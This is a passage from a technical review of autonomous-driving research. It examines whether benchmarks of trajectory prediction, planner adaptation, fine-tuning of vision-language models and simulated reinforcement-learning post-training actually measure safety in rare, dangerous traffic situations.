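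SAML's Tail Index also depends on model errors. In each batch, training sorts the index values and the model's forecasting errors separately, then penalises the difference between the two sorted lists. Rao, Wang and colleagues expect this to make the index rise with difficulty, but the sorting discards which index belongs to which error. If three samples have errors of 1, 2 and 9 and indices of 9, 1 and 2 respectively, the penalty is zero, even though the easiest sample has the highest index.

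Both groups also rank the test samples separately for each model, as in the SAML table above. The rankings then don't depend on a single baseline, but "hard" still means hard to predict, which can be very different from dangerous. Rao, Liao and colleagues measured the overlap between their three definitions as the number of samples in both sets divided by the number in either. The top 5% by prediction error and the top 5% by collision risk had an overlap of 1.4%, compared with 2.6% for two random sets of that size. The samples that Trajectron++ predicted worst therefore included about 3% of the most dangerous ones, while a random selection would have included 5%.

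At looser thresholds, the overlap is almost exactly what chance would produce (10.7% for the top 20%, compared with an expected 11.1%). The paper interprets the shrinking overlap as evidence that the definitions complement each other, but the overlap expected by chance shrinks too. Danger was related to difficulty for SAIL, whose average error over six seconds was 1.14 m on the riskiest 1% of samples and 0.62 m on ordinary ones. Still, a test set built from Trajectron++'s errors would be a poor source of near misses. On the riskiest 1%, SAIL's final error was 9% lower than the older Q-EANet's at six seconds, but only 1 cm lower at one second.

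### Moving a planner to another city

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, add a Gaussian process to an existing end-to-end planner. A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones, and it also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. RoCA stores 112 groups of 64 recorded paths, some for the car itself and some for surrounding vehicles, and learns a matching feature vector for each path. For a new scene with features $e$, it picks a group and calculates a path and a variance:

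$$\hat p = \bar w + \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}(W - \bar w)$$

$$\sigma^2 = \kappa(e) - \kappa(e,B)\,\kappa(B)^{-1}\kappa(e,B)^{\top} + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$$

Here $B$ contains the group's feature vectors, $W$ its paths and $\bar w$ their mean, while $\kappa$ measures similarity. The planned path is the group's mean, corrected towards the paths that go with the most similar features. If nothing in the group is similar, $\kappa(e,B)$ is close to zero, and RoCA returns the mean path with the highest possible variance. This would happen with a burning vehicle whose features matched nothing in storage, and the variance would at least show that RoCA had stored no similar example.

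The Gaussian process can plan the path itself or act as a teacher while the base planner trains. As a teacher, it also works in a new city where nobody has processed the recorded paths yet, because its own predictions replace them. Yasarla and colleagues trained two small planners in Boston and tested them in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left:

| Adaptation to Singapore | VAD-T: path error, collision rate | SparseDrive-S: path error, collision rate |
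|---|---|---|
| None | 1.245 m, 0.430% | 0.904 m, 0.174% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded paths | 1.193 m, 0.263% | 0.544 m, 0.114% |
| RoCA without recorded paths | 1.025 m, 0.192% | 0.711 m, 0.132% |
| RoCA with recorded paths | 0.946 m, 0.178% | 0.492 m, 0.096% |

When the two methods use the same recorded paths, RoCA beats ordinary fine-tuning for both planners. For SparseDrive-S, however, ordinary fine-tuning already provides most of the improvement. RoCA lowers the collision rate by a further 0.018 percentage points, or about one plan in 5,600, and the validation set for both cities together has about 6,000 samples.

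The variance proved useful for choosing data. When Yasarla and colleagues used RoCA to move SparseDrive-S from Singapore to Boston, fine-tuning on the 15% of Boston samples with the highest variance gave a path error of 0.513 m, compared with 0.511 m for all the samples and 0.552 m for a random 15%. Cities differ mostly in ways that are common in the new city's data, so this result doesn't show that selecting by variance would find a one-in-a-million event. It also doesn't test the harder case of a situation unlike anything in training, for which the domain-adaptation bound gives almost no guarantee.

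### Three rare manoeuvres

Yasarla and colleagues also report the average path error over three seconds in three uncommon manoeuvres:

| Version of VAD-T | Resuming from a stop | Overtaking | Three-point turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.75 m | 1.32 m | 1.83 m |
| With RoCA as a teacher | 1.13 m | 1.21 m | 1.72 m |
| With RoCA planning the path | 0.95 m | 1.00 m | 1.41 m |

These are reductions of 46%, 24% and 23%. The paper omits collision rates for these manoeuvres because there are so few samples, but doesn't give the number of samples. Its comparison figures come from *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (2024), by Tian, Li and colleagues, who picked out the manoeuvres by hand. Their test had 40 frames from eight scenes for resuming from a stop, 102 frames for overtaking, and 25 frames from a single scene for the three-point turn.

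If RoCA's test used the same frames, the third column covers one turn on one street, about 12 seconds of driving. The 25 frames overlap heavily, so we can't tell from them how the planner would handle a different three-point turn. When Tian and colleagues added 40 artificial three-point turns to the training data of their own planner, TOKEN, its error fell from 1.43 m to 0.90 m, but this was also measured on that one turn.

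The largest improvement also came in the least dangerous manoeuvre, resuming from a stop. A planner that stays stationary when the recorded driver sets off has a large path error but may not hit anything. Tian and colleagues recorded no collisions in these frames for PARA-Drive, another end-to-end planner.

### Path error and collisions

All of these experiments measure how closely a forecast or plan matches recorded behavior. Testing on held-out scenes is a fair way to check whether the match carries over to new recordings, but even a large improvement might not prevent a crash. SAML and SAIL don't control a car, so their effect on safety depends on the planner that uses their forecasts. The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is 1.6 m off to the side can leave a merging car in its original lane, while one that is 1.6 m too far ahead still shows the merge.

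A planner can score well on nuScenes without camera images. AD-MLP plans only from the car's own recent motion, yet its path error in RoCA's main comparison is 0.66 m, compared with 0.91 m for VAD-T and 0.64 m for VAD-T with RoCA planning the path. On the 689 samples in which the car has to turn, AD-MLP still has a lower path error than the original VAD-T (1.13 m against 1.27 m), but a higher collision rate (1.40% against 0.39%). Gao and colleagues note that path error on nuScenes rewards a model for continuing the car's current motion.

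Fine-tuning can also reduce path error while raising the collision rate. When Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive-S on artificially darkened images, its path error fell from 0.577 m to 0.547 m, but its collision rate rose from 0.145% to 0.228%. The increase is only about five more colliding plans in 6,000, so it may be due to chance, but anyone measuring only path error would have judged the fine-tuning a success. With RoCA, both measures improved.

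Path error is more informative about closed-loop driving in harder scenes. In *DriveE2E*, a benchmark built from real traffic at junctions, AD-MLP had both the highest path error and the worst closed-loop driving. Path error again did not reliably rank the better planners, however. VAD had the lowest path error, but UniAD drove best, completing 47% of its tests. The mismatch is even clearer in the results that Wang and colleagues collected, where VAD and Hydra-NeXt had almost identical path errors (0.91 m and 0.92 m), but VAD completed 10% of its closed-loop routes without an infraction and Hydra-NeXt completed 48%.

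A recording also fixes how far the car gets. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, points out that replay therefore can't show whether a planner is safer because it makes less progress, or makes more progress by being less safe. This matters when overtaking a parked car, because waiting behind it is usually safe but pulling out too late is not. RoCA reduced VAD-T's path error in that manoeuvre by 24%, but Yasarla and colleagues tested it only in open loop, so the result doesn't show whether the car would have met oncoming traffic in the other lane.

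## Fine-tuning vision-language models and what they forget

The nuScenes dataset probably contains few examples of flocks of geese or loads that have fallen off lorries, so a planner trained only on it has little chance to learn about them. A vision-language model is trained on many internet pictures of geese, and developers hope that it will recognise them on a road too. But the model still has to learn to drive, and fine-tuning it on driving data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses the useful knowledge it gained from its earlier training.

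Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMoT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model with about four billion parameters, on two sets of driving questions. Its score on questions about hypothetical paths for the car rose from 18.2 to 67.8, while its score for general understanding of traffic scenes barely changed (67.0 to 67.2). But its accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell from 81.4% to 52.4%, and its score on questions about infographics fell from 89.3 to 50.2. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which fine-tuning made planned paths more accurate and written reasoning worse. Driving doesn't require reading infographics, so it matters more whether a fine-tuned model also stops detecting unusual objects on the road.

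### Fidelity Driving Bench

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, built a benchmark called Fidelity Driving Bench to measure this. They combined 14 driving datasets that already had text annotations with WOD-E2E, for which a large vision-language model, Qwen3VL-235B, wrote the descriptions. Most of the result is a training set of 180,000 scenes from 15 sources, with over 900,000 questions and answers. The test images come from the same pool, and Mao and colleagues selected them in four steps:

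1. A language model reads the annotations and lists the elements of each scene, such as a bus, a traffic cone or a goose.
2. Each element $e$ gets a rarity score that depends on how many of the $N$ images contain it ($n_e$), with a small constant $\alpha$ to avoid division by zero:

$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

3. Each image $i$ gets the sum of its elements' scores, with a correction for images that contain many objects:

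$$R(i) = \Big(\sum_{e} r(e)\Big) \times \frac{k+1}{k\,(1-b+b\,n_i/\bar n)+1}$$

4. Qwen3VL-235B writes new descriptions of the 2,500 or so highest-scoring images and lists the noteworthy objects in each. People correct its mistakes and keep the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon scenes.

In the second formula, $n_i$ is the number of objects in the image, $\bar n$ is the average number, and $k$ and $b$ control the strength of the correction. Suppose there are 200,000 images, $\alpha$ is 1 and the logarithm is natural. If geese appear in 20 images and cars in 150,000, a goose scores 9.2 and a car scores 0.3. The correction factor is 1 for an image with the average number of objects. With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, it falls to 0.53 for an image with three times that number, so a crowded street doesn't score highly just because its description is long.

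The score adds up elements separately, so it is better at finding rare objects than rare situations. Moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking would each score low, and an image with all four would also score low, no matter how rarely they occur together. An element that appears in a tenth of images scores 2.3, so four such elements score as much as one goose.

The benchmark has three tasks: describing the scene, answering questions about traffic, and listing noteworthy objects. For the third, a language model acts as judge and compares the answer with the reference list. Each object on the list scores 1 if the model clearly perceived it, 0.5 if it did so vaguely, and 0 if it missed it. The average is the model's recall, and the Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) compares recall before and after fine-tuning on the 1,000 test images:

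$$\text{KRR} = \frac{\text{recall of the fine-tuned model}}{\text{recall of its base model}}$$

### How much driving models kept

Mao and colleagues tested ten published driving models. The table shows eight of them, with recall on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Recall before | Recall after | KRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecogDrive-8B | 13 datasets | 55.2 | 41.3 | 74% |
| RecogDrive-2B | 13 datasets | 50.8 | 36.1 | 71% |
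| ImpromptuVLA-3B | One dataset drawn from 8 sources | 36.8 | 25.2 | 68.4% |
| Mini-Intern (BDD-X) | One dataset | 37.1 | 19.8 | 53.5% |
| SafeAuto (DriveLM) | One dataset | 19.1 | 8.3 | 41.8% |
| Mini-Intern (DriveLM) | One dataset | 37.1 | 13.3 | 35.9% |
| SafeAuto (BDD-X) | One dataset | 19.1 | 6.1 | 31.5% |
| WiseAD | Three datasets | 19.7 | 5.2 | 30% |

(Some of the published rates don't quite match the recalls. WiseAD's should be 26%.)

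RecogDrive-8B lost about a quarter of its base model's recall. In one of the paper's examples, it missed kerbs and rocks that the base model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. The four models fine-tuned on a single-source dataset lost about half or more of their base models' recall.

Mao and colleagues conclude that diverse training data limit forgetting. The table fits this conclusion, but its models also differ in base model and training method, and comparisons between models with the same base are less clear. InternVL2-4B, the base of both Mini-Intern models, kept 43.2% after LoRA training on Mao and colleagues' 15-source data, which is more than after training on DriveLM alone but less than after training on BDD-X alone. Qwen2.5VL-3B, the base of ImpromptuVLA-3B, kept 64.3% after full fine-tuning on the 15-source data, compared with ImpromptuVLA's 68.4%. RecogDrive may also have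 an unfair advantage, because it was trained on several of the public datasets that supplied the pool of test images, and its training data could have included some of those images.

A model with a high retention rate can still miss many objects. After LoRA training, RecogDrive-2B and the much smaller LLaVA-OV-0.5B both had a retention rate of 71%, but LLaVA-OV-0.5B's recall was only 18.6, about half of RecogDrive-2B's.

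### LoRA and the Drive Expert Adapter

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so one might expect it to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5VL-3B it made almost no difference:

| Version of Qwen2.5VL-3B | Recall | KRR | Traffic questions | Scene description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 36.8 | – | 28.7 | 56.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 | 54.7 |
| LoRA | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 | 53.1 |
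| Expert module only | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 | 57.7 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 | 58.8 |

LoRA also made the model worse at answering traffic questions, the task a developer would fine-tune it for. The same happened with three of the five other base models that Mao and colleagues trained with LoRA. All six models lost between 29% and 57% of their recall.

Their alternative, the Drive Expert Adapter, also leaves the original model frozen and adds two parts. The first is a prompt adapter, which stores a set of learned vectors for each family of questions. For each question, it selects the vectors that best match the question's meaning and places them before the input. These vectors act as an extra instruction, learned in training rather than written in words. Mao and colleagues added the prompt adapter because they believe full fine-tuning ties a model too closely to the wording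 of its training questions.

The second part is a module of several LoRA "experts", each suited to conditions such as busy junctions, motorway merging or bad weather. A small gating network uses the prompt and cues such as visibility and traffic density to set how much each expert contributes. In fog, the model can therefore rely mainly on the bad-weather expert, and learning about fog need not change how it handles a clear junction.

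With both parts, the model did best on traffic questions and kept 79.0% of its recall, but that recall of 29.0 is well below the original model's 36.8. Full fine-tuning lowered recall by 13.2 points, and the adapter prevented 5.4 points of that loss. A developer who only wanted to detect unusual objects would do better not to fine-tune the model, and perhaps to run it alongside a separate driving model.

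### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model with lower recall may still be able to recognise a goose. After LoRA training, removing the added matrices restores the original model exactly. RecogDrive-8B's recall fell by a quarter, but its score for describing scenes fell only from 66.8 to 65.0, which also suggests that the loss isn't complete. Fine-tuning may have taught it that some objects aren't worth listing in a driving answer. The retention rate counts these omissions as forgetting, whether or not the model can still see the objects.

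Using language models as judges is a smaller problem than it might seem. Mao and colleagues repeated the assessment with judges from three developers, and the models' rankings hardly changed. But all three judges used the same reference lists, so comparing their results can't reveal objects that Qwen3VL-235B and the human reviewers both overlooked.

A more serious limitation is that the benchmark scores answers and not driving. A model could mention the geese in its answer and still plan a path through them, or omit them and still brake. Wagner and colleagues found that written explanations often don't match planned paths. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) reports that removing a driving model's written reasoning changed its planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them much more. A system can be designed so that its planning depends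 more on its reasoning. *Outcome-Guided Distillation* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the written reasoning into a separate network that plans the path, and reports nearly 24% better performance than the same system without reasoning.

### CoLT-Drive

Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *CoLT-Drive*, ask models what the car should do, which is a step closer to driving. These researchers at Nvidia took 29 ordinary road scenes and used an image-editing model to insert one of 50 kinds of object 15 to 35 metres ahead, leaving the road, the car's motion and its route unchanged. The objects fall into five categories:

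- living things, such as a dog or a flock of geese
- rigid objects, such as a shopping cart
- road hazards, such as a pothole
- full blockages, such as a fallen tree
- harmless distractions, such as a shadow or a plastic bag

Some pairs look alike but call for different actions. A car should slow down for an upright cardboard box and steer around it, but it can drive over a flat piece of cardboard. Tang and colleagues also place the same dog on the left, in the centre and on the right of the lane, which changes the direction the car should move.

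The model must choose one action for speed (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) and one for steering (keep lane, nudge left or right, or change lane left or right). Three reviewers decided which pairs of actions were acceptable in each image, and they independently gave identical answers for 78.5% of images. Each image has a second version without the surrounding vehicles, for a total of 3,536 images. These come from only 29 underlying scenes, so they provide much less independent evidence than 3,536 images of different scenes would.

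Tang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-2B, a model small enough to be a candidate for use in a car, and adapted it using about 200,000 samples of ordinary driving. Their method, knowledge-preserving adaptation (KPA), has three steps:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model with LoRA to obtain a driving expert.
2. They merge the expert's weights with the original ones, going only 8% of the way from the original to the expert.
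3. They freeze the merged model and add six small LoRA experts to its last ten layers. For an input $x$, a layer with frozen weights $W_0$ then produces

$$y = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{e=1}^{6}\pi_e(x)\,\Delta_e(x)$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the correction from expert $e$, $\pi_e$ is its share and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. During training, the correct action for each sample shows whether it involves routine driving, a deliberate manoeuvre or a reaction to a hazard, and the training program encourages different mixtures of experts for the three. In use, the shares depend only on the input.

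The results show how misleading a test on ordinary driving can be. The last column gives accuracy on written questions from a US driving exam:

| Version of Qwen3-VL-2B | Ordinary driving | CoLT-Drive | Driving exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.4% | 50.3% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 58.3% | 32.4% | 74.1% |
| Merged model | 55.9% | 53.0% | 75.2% |
| KPA | 52.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% |

Judged on ordinary driving alone, LoRA would look like the best method, even though it cost the model over a third of its accuracy with inserted objects. The merged model kept 95% of LoRA's gain in ordinary driving and lost nothing on CoLT-Drive, so most of the change that LoRA made to the weights seems to have been unnecessary. (The untouched model's 12.4% exaggerates how badly it drives. Always answering "slow down, keep lane" would score 24.7%, so the model had probably not learned which label the dataset expects.)

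On the images with surrounding traffic, 900 of the LoRA version's 1,156 errors were failures to identify the object, compared with 51 of 907 for the untouched model. Tang and colleagues counted these with a keyword search, so the numbers are approximate. None of their training changed the image encoder, and a test of its features gave identical accuracy for every version. Information about the object therefore still reached the language part of the LoRA version, which either did not use it or no longer mentioned it. The LoRA version also scored lower without the other vehicles (30.2%) than with them (34.6%), while the untouched model did better without them. The LoRA version may have learned to rely on the surrounding traffic, which would be little help with a fallen tree on an empty road.

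KPA's improvement is very uneven. On the images with traffic, it was more accurate than the untouched model for living things (82.5% versus 36.2%) and full blockages (69.7% versus 38.3%), but less accurate for rigid objects (22.2% versus 30.0%) and harmless ones (83.7% versus 91.0%). A model that slowed down in its lane whenever it saw anything unusual would produce much the same pattern, and KPA did answer "slow down" in 84.7% of cases. It chose to keep its speed in only 9.3%, although about a quarter of the images contain a harmless object, so it must have chosen something else for at least six in ten of those. The accuracy figures hide this caution because the reviewers often accepted slowing down for a harmless object. On a real road, slowing down for every shadow and plastic bag would annoy passengers and could get the car hit from behind.

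Tang and colleagues point out that KPA isn't cautious everywhere, since it kept its speed in 48.3% of ordinary driving samples. This shows that it reacts to the inserted objects, which is valuable, but not that it can tell them apart. Because the benchmark scores each image separately, it doesn't directly measure whether a model changes its answer when the object changes. It would if it gave credit only when the model got both images of a contrasting pair right.

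KPA's advantage over LoRA did carry over to real photographs. On 75 images of naturally occurring unusual scenes, KPA scored 61.3%, the untouched model 49.3% and the LoRA version 30.7%. KPA got 23 more images right than the LoRA version, but only nine more than the untouched model, which is too few to be sure of a difference.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. When Tang and colleagues asked KPA for an action without first telling it to identify the object and consider the constraints, its accuracy fell by 16 points, more than when they removed any part of the training method. A larger model also helps. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.5% without any driving training, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.0%. But Qwen3-VL-8B needs almost four times as much memory as KPA and scored only 29.1% in ordinary driving.

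### Planned paths with frozen models

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FROST-Drive*, tested whether forgetting affects the path a model plans. They took the image encoder from InternVL3, a general vision-language model, and trained a new planner behind it on WOD-E2E. In one version they left the encoder frozen, and in another they fine-tuned it along with the planner. They also tried standard encoders without any language training:

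| Image encoder | Rater Feedback Score | Distance error over 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, frozen | 7.39 | 3.08 m |
| Standard, fine-tuned | 7.79 | 2.15 m |
| From the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, fine-tuned | 8.13 | 2.19 m |
| From the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, frozen | 8.17 | 1.88 m |
| From the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3, frozen | 8.24 | 1.74 m |

Freezing the 14-billion-parameter model's encoder reduced the distance error by 14% but hardly changed the score. On the validation scenes, Dong and colleagues treated the recorded path as the only reference and gave it 10 points, so the score, like the distance error, measures resemblance to the recorded driver rather than human judgement. The averages cover every type of scene, so they can't show whether freezing helped most with unusual objects, as it should if the benefit comes from retained knowledge.

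Freezing the encoder is not enough to prevent forgetting when a language model sits between the images and the decision. Tang and colleagues' LoRA version had a frozen encoder and still lost 18 points on CoLT-Drive. Huang and colleagues therefore freeze all of Qwen3-VL-4B in their driving system, AutoMoT, and train a separate 1.6-billion-parameter network that uses the frozen model's internal features to plan the path. On nuScenes, AutoMoT had an average path error of 0.32 m and a collision rate of 0.07%, as good as or better than most systems that fine-tune their vision-language model. In closed-loop simulation on Bench2Drive, it completed 70.0% of routes, or 74.1% with an extra network that refines the path.

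Those results suggest that a developer can avoid forgetting without giving up performance in ordinary driving. They are weaker evidence that the preserved knowledge helps. DriveTransformer and TransFuser++ have no vision-language model. DriveTransformer matched AutoMoT's collision rate on nuScenes with a path error only 1 cm higher, and TransFuser++ completed 67.3% of routes on Bench2Drive.

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) combines fine-tuning with freezing. Its developers first fine-tune the vision-language model on a mix of driving and general data, then freeze it and train a separate planner. Mixing in general data is a common remedy for forgetting in robotics too, although *Actions as Language* (2025) warns that finding the right mixture takes many training runs. The system scored 7.91 on WOD-E2E's test set, where human ratings determine the score, while the much smaller GGDriver scored 8.11.

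## Training on reconstructed and generated dangerous situations

Most of the adaptation methods described so far train a model on fixed recordings, which don't include the views from positions its own mistakes would lead to. A simulator can supply those views by letting the model drive through the scene. With reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely.

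*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for post-training, which is any training after the first large run. Its system, also called World Engine, finds recorded scenes in which a model fails, rebuilds them in 3D, varies the traffic and trains the model on the resulting scenes. The researchers tested it on public data and on a commercial driving system made by Huawei, where several of them work.

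### Finding and rebuilding failures

The base model for the public experiments is an end-to-end network with 58.3 million parameters that scores a fixed list of candidate paths and picks the best. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate human drivers on half of NAVSIM's training scenes, which come from the public nuPlan recordings. They then simulated its plan for each of those scenes against the recorded traffic, using a map and simple boxes for the road users. If the simulated car hit something or left the road, they marked the scene as a failure.

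This produced 5,340 scenes, about 10% of those the model had trained on. "Long tail" therefore means situations the base model gets wrong, which may include ones drivers meet every day. The search also can't find types of events that are missing from the recordings, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a developer who has no recordings of a burning vehicle can't use this method to reconstruct such a scene.

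World Engine rebuilds each scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of soft, coloured ellipsoids. Each ellipsoid has a position, orientation, size, opacity and colour. To find the colour of a pixel, the renderer sorts the ellipsoids by distance and calculates

$$c = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of ellipsoid $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that passes through the ellipsoids in front. An optimiser adjusts the cloud until the rendered images match the recorded ones, while lidar measurements help to keep surfaces at the right distance.

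Moving road users have their own ellipsoids, so the simulator can shift a car sideways without disturbing the road behind it. It can also render the view from places where the recording car never was, but the images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. This is a particular problem in dangerous scenes, because an emergency swerve takes the car to where the images are least reliable.

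### Varying the traffic

A diffusion model generates new behaviour for the surrounding traffic. It represents a scene as a table of numbers $x^0$, with the position, heading, speed and size of every road user at every moment. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a recorded table,

$$x^k = \alpha_k x^0 + \sigma_k \epsilon$$

and a network learns to estimate the noise from the result and the map. (Here $\alpha_k$ and $\sigma_k$ set the proportions of recording and noise.) To generate a new scene, the network starts from pure noise and removes its estimate in steps. Each entry in the table can have its own noise level, so a developer can fix where a car starts and where it ends up and let the network fill in the movement between.

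World Engine chooses the end points in two ways:

- Scenario copy moves the recorded end point of each nearby road user by up to 1 m in a random direction, which gives mild variations of the original scene.
- Intent attack picks one of the road users closest to the car, for example one of the nearest three, and gives it an end point within a metre or two of the car's own. A neighbour that stayed in its lane in the recording may now cut in.

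Software then adjusts the generated movements so that real vehicles could follow them. It rejects scenes where vehicles collide at the start or leave the road. In the paper's example settings, the process stops after ten accepted variations or 30 failures in a row.

These checks don't guarantee that the car can avoid a crash later in the scene. Suppose a generated car merges 2 m ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s. The formula used earlier for the Waymo cut-in gives a required deceleration of 16 m/s² for the car behind, which is more than its tyres can deliver. If that car also has no room to swerve, every path ends in a crash and gets the same reward of zero, so training on the scene doesn't favour any response over another.

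### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Li and colleagues write the post-training objective as

$$\max_{\phi}\; E_{\tau\sim p}\left[R(\tau) - \lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a drive, $R(\tau)$ is its total reward, $o_t$ is what the cameras show at time $t$, $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen base model. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities $\pi_\phi$ assigns to the candidate paths differ from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

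For a single decision, the penalty makes the best new probability of an action $a$ with reward $r(a)$ proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose the base model brakes hard for a cut-in with a probability of 1% and otherwise drives on, and that braking earns 0.8 and driving on earns nothing. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probability of braking rises to 97%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it rises only to 5%. If the base model's probability of braking were one in a million, even $\lambda = 0.1$ would raise it only to 0.3%. A penalty that protects ordinary driving can therefore also prevent the model from learning a response that the base model almost never gives.

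The drives come from a mixture of recordings and simulation, $p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{real}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{sim}}$. The recordings help limit forgetting because the KL penalty acts directly only on images that appear in training. Ordinary scenes in the mixture also provide a training signal for good ordinary driving, which is lost when a developer trains on critical events alone, as in the estimator of Liu and Feng's Theorem 1. World Engine keeps mainly the moments of the simulated drives that are at or near a failure. The public experiment used 31,508 generated frames, about six for each of the 5,340 scenes.

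The reward at each step is

$$r = r_{\text{collision}}\; r_{\text{road}} \times \frac{5\,r_{\text{progress}} + 5\,r_{\text{TTC}} + 2\,r_{\text{comfort}}}{12}$$

If the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road, one of the first two factors is zero, which makes the whole reward zero. A single collision with a parked car or another static object halves the reward. The term $r_{\text{TTC}}$ is 1 if the time to collision stays above one second and 0 otherwise.

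Li and colleagues report that equal weights for progress and time to collision helped to prevent the car from stopping indefinitely or rushing through near misses. But the formula still penalizes a crash too lightly. A car that stands still safely and comfortably scores 7/12, or 0.58, and one that completes its route cleanly scores 1. If a whole manoeuvre received one such score, and moving could end only cleanly or in a crash, then moving would score higher on average than standing still whenever the chance of a crash was below 42%.

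The reward is also almost identical to the PDM Score, which uses the same five components and weights. A higher PDM Score after post-training therefore comes partly from training on the test's own formula.

### Results on 288 rare scenes

The rare test set consists of 288 of NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, chosen because baseline models were likely to fail in them. In closed loop, the model drives for four seconds in the rebuilt scene and succeeds if it neither causes a collision nor leaves the road. Its progress is measured against that of the recorded human driver.

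| Post-training | Open-loop PDMS, common scenes | Open-loop PDMS, rare scenes | Closed-loop success, rare | Progress, rare | Closed-loop PDMS, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.64 | 47.14 | 73.66% | 46.71 | 60.98 |
| Imitation of rare recordings | 87.50 | 52.55 | 74.51% | 47.59 | 61.87 |
| Reinforcement learning on common recordings | 87.69 | 49.36 | 69.63% | 51.02 | 60.21 |
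| Reinforcement learning on rare recordings | 88.51 | 59.20 | 73.35% | 51.86 | 62.78 |
| Synthetic replays of rare scenes | 82.61 | 62.69 | 87.20% | 32.49 | 63.22 |
| Simulated drives, without generated traffic | 88.53 | 61.88 | 77.96% | 56.74 | 67.33 |
| Full method | 88.95 | 59.83 | 88.89% | 47.66 | 70.12 |

The full method succeeds in about 44 more scenes than the base model, an improvement of 15 percentage points, give or take about 6 if the two results are treated as independent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Its progress is almost the same as the base model's, so it didn't avoid crashes merely by driving more slowly.

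Choosing scenes in which baseline models tend to fail could exaggerate the gain, because some of those failures would disappear in any retrained model. In the table, however, post-training the same base model on common or rare recordings did not raise its success rate on the same scenes, so selection alone can't account for the 15-point gain.

The model trained on synthetic replays came within two percentage points of the full method's success rate, a difference of about five scenes. But it made 30% less progress than the base model and got worse in common scenes. Each test lasts only four seconds, so a slow car may not reach the hazard before the test ends. A developer who looked only at the success rate would miss that training on the replays had made the car slower.

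The open-loop scores would also have been a poor guide. On rare scenes, synthetic replays scored highest and the full method came third, barely ahead of training on rare recordings, even though that training had no effect on closed-loop success.

### Why rare recordings did not help in closed loop

Reinforcement learning on recordings of rare scenes raised the open-loop score on such scenes by 12 points, but closed-loop success barely changed, going from 73.66% to 73.35%. The model had learned to plan better from the positions in the recordings. In closed loop, its own errors soon take it away from those positions, and it has to plan from new ones.

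In a simulated drive, the model can train from the positions it reaches after braking late, and its reward from that point depends on what it does next. The openpilot adaptation described earlier relied on the same principle.

This explanation is plausible, but the table supports it less clearly than it seems to. Letting the model drive in simulation without generated traffic raised success by only four points over the base model, which is within the margin of error. Success rose much more with synthetic replays and with the full method. If the replays also contain generated behaviour, as their name suggests, most of the gain may come from the generated traffic. Interactive driving would then mainly explain why the full method kept its progress and its performance in common scenes.

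Some of the advantage of the models trained in World Engine could also come from adapting to the renderer's blurs and artefacts. All the closed-loop tests use rendered images, which these models had trained on, while a model post-trained on rare recordings was presumably trained only on real camera images. Post-training on rendered copies of the original scenes, with the traffic unchanged and the car on its recorded path, would measure that effect.

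The test traffic differs from the training traffic because other vehicles in the tests follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that adjusts a car's speed according to its distance from the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. The gain from generated traffic therefore carried over to vehicles that the diffusion model did not control. But these vehicles react only by speeding up or slowing down in their lanes, so the 288 scenes are a weak test of the sudden cut-ins that intent attack generates.

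### The comparison with more pre-training data

Li and colleagues also asked how much ordinary data would produce the same improvement. They pre-trained versions of the model on between 12.5% and 100% of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes. More data steadily improved results in common scenes, but the gains in rare ones levelled off. The model pre-trained on half the scenes and then trained with World Engine beat the model pre-trained on all of them in open-loop tests on common and rare scenes and in closed-loop success.

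The measurements therefore show that post-training improved the base model more than doubling its training data did. The claims that it was worth about 10 times the data, in the paper's text, or 14 times, in a figure caption, are extrapolations. The *World Engine* project page lists the factor of 14 among its headline results without calling it an extrapolation. Fourteen times the base model's data would be about 720,000 scenes, seven times the most that Li and colleagues used for any model.

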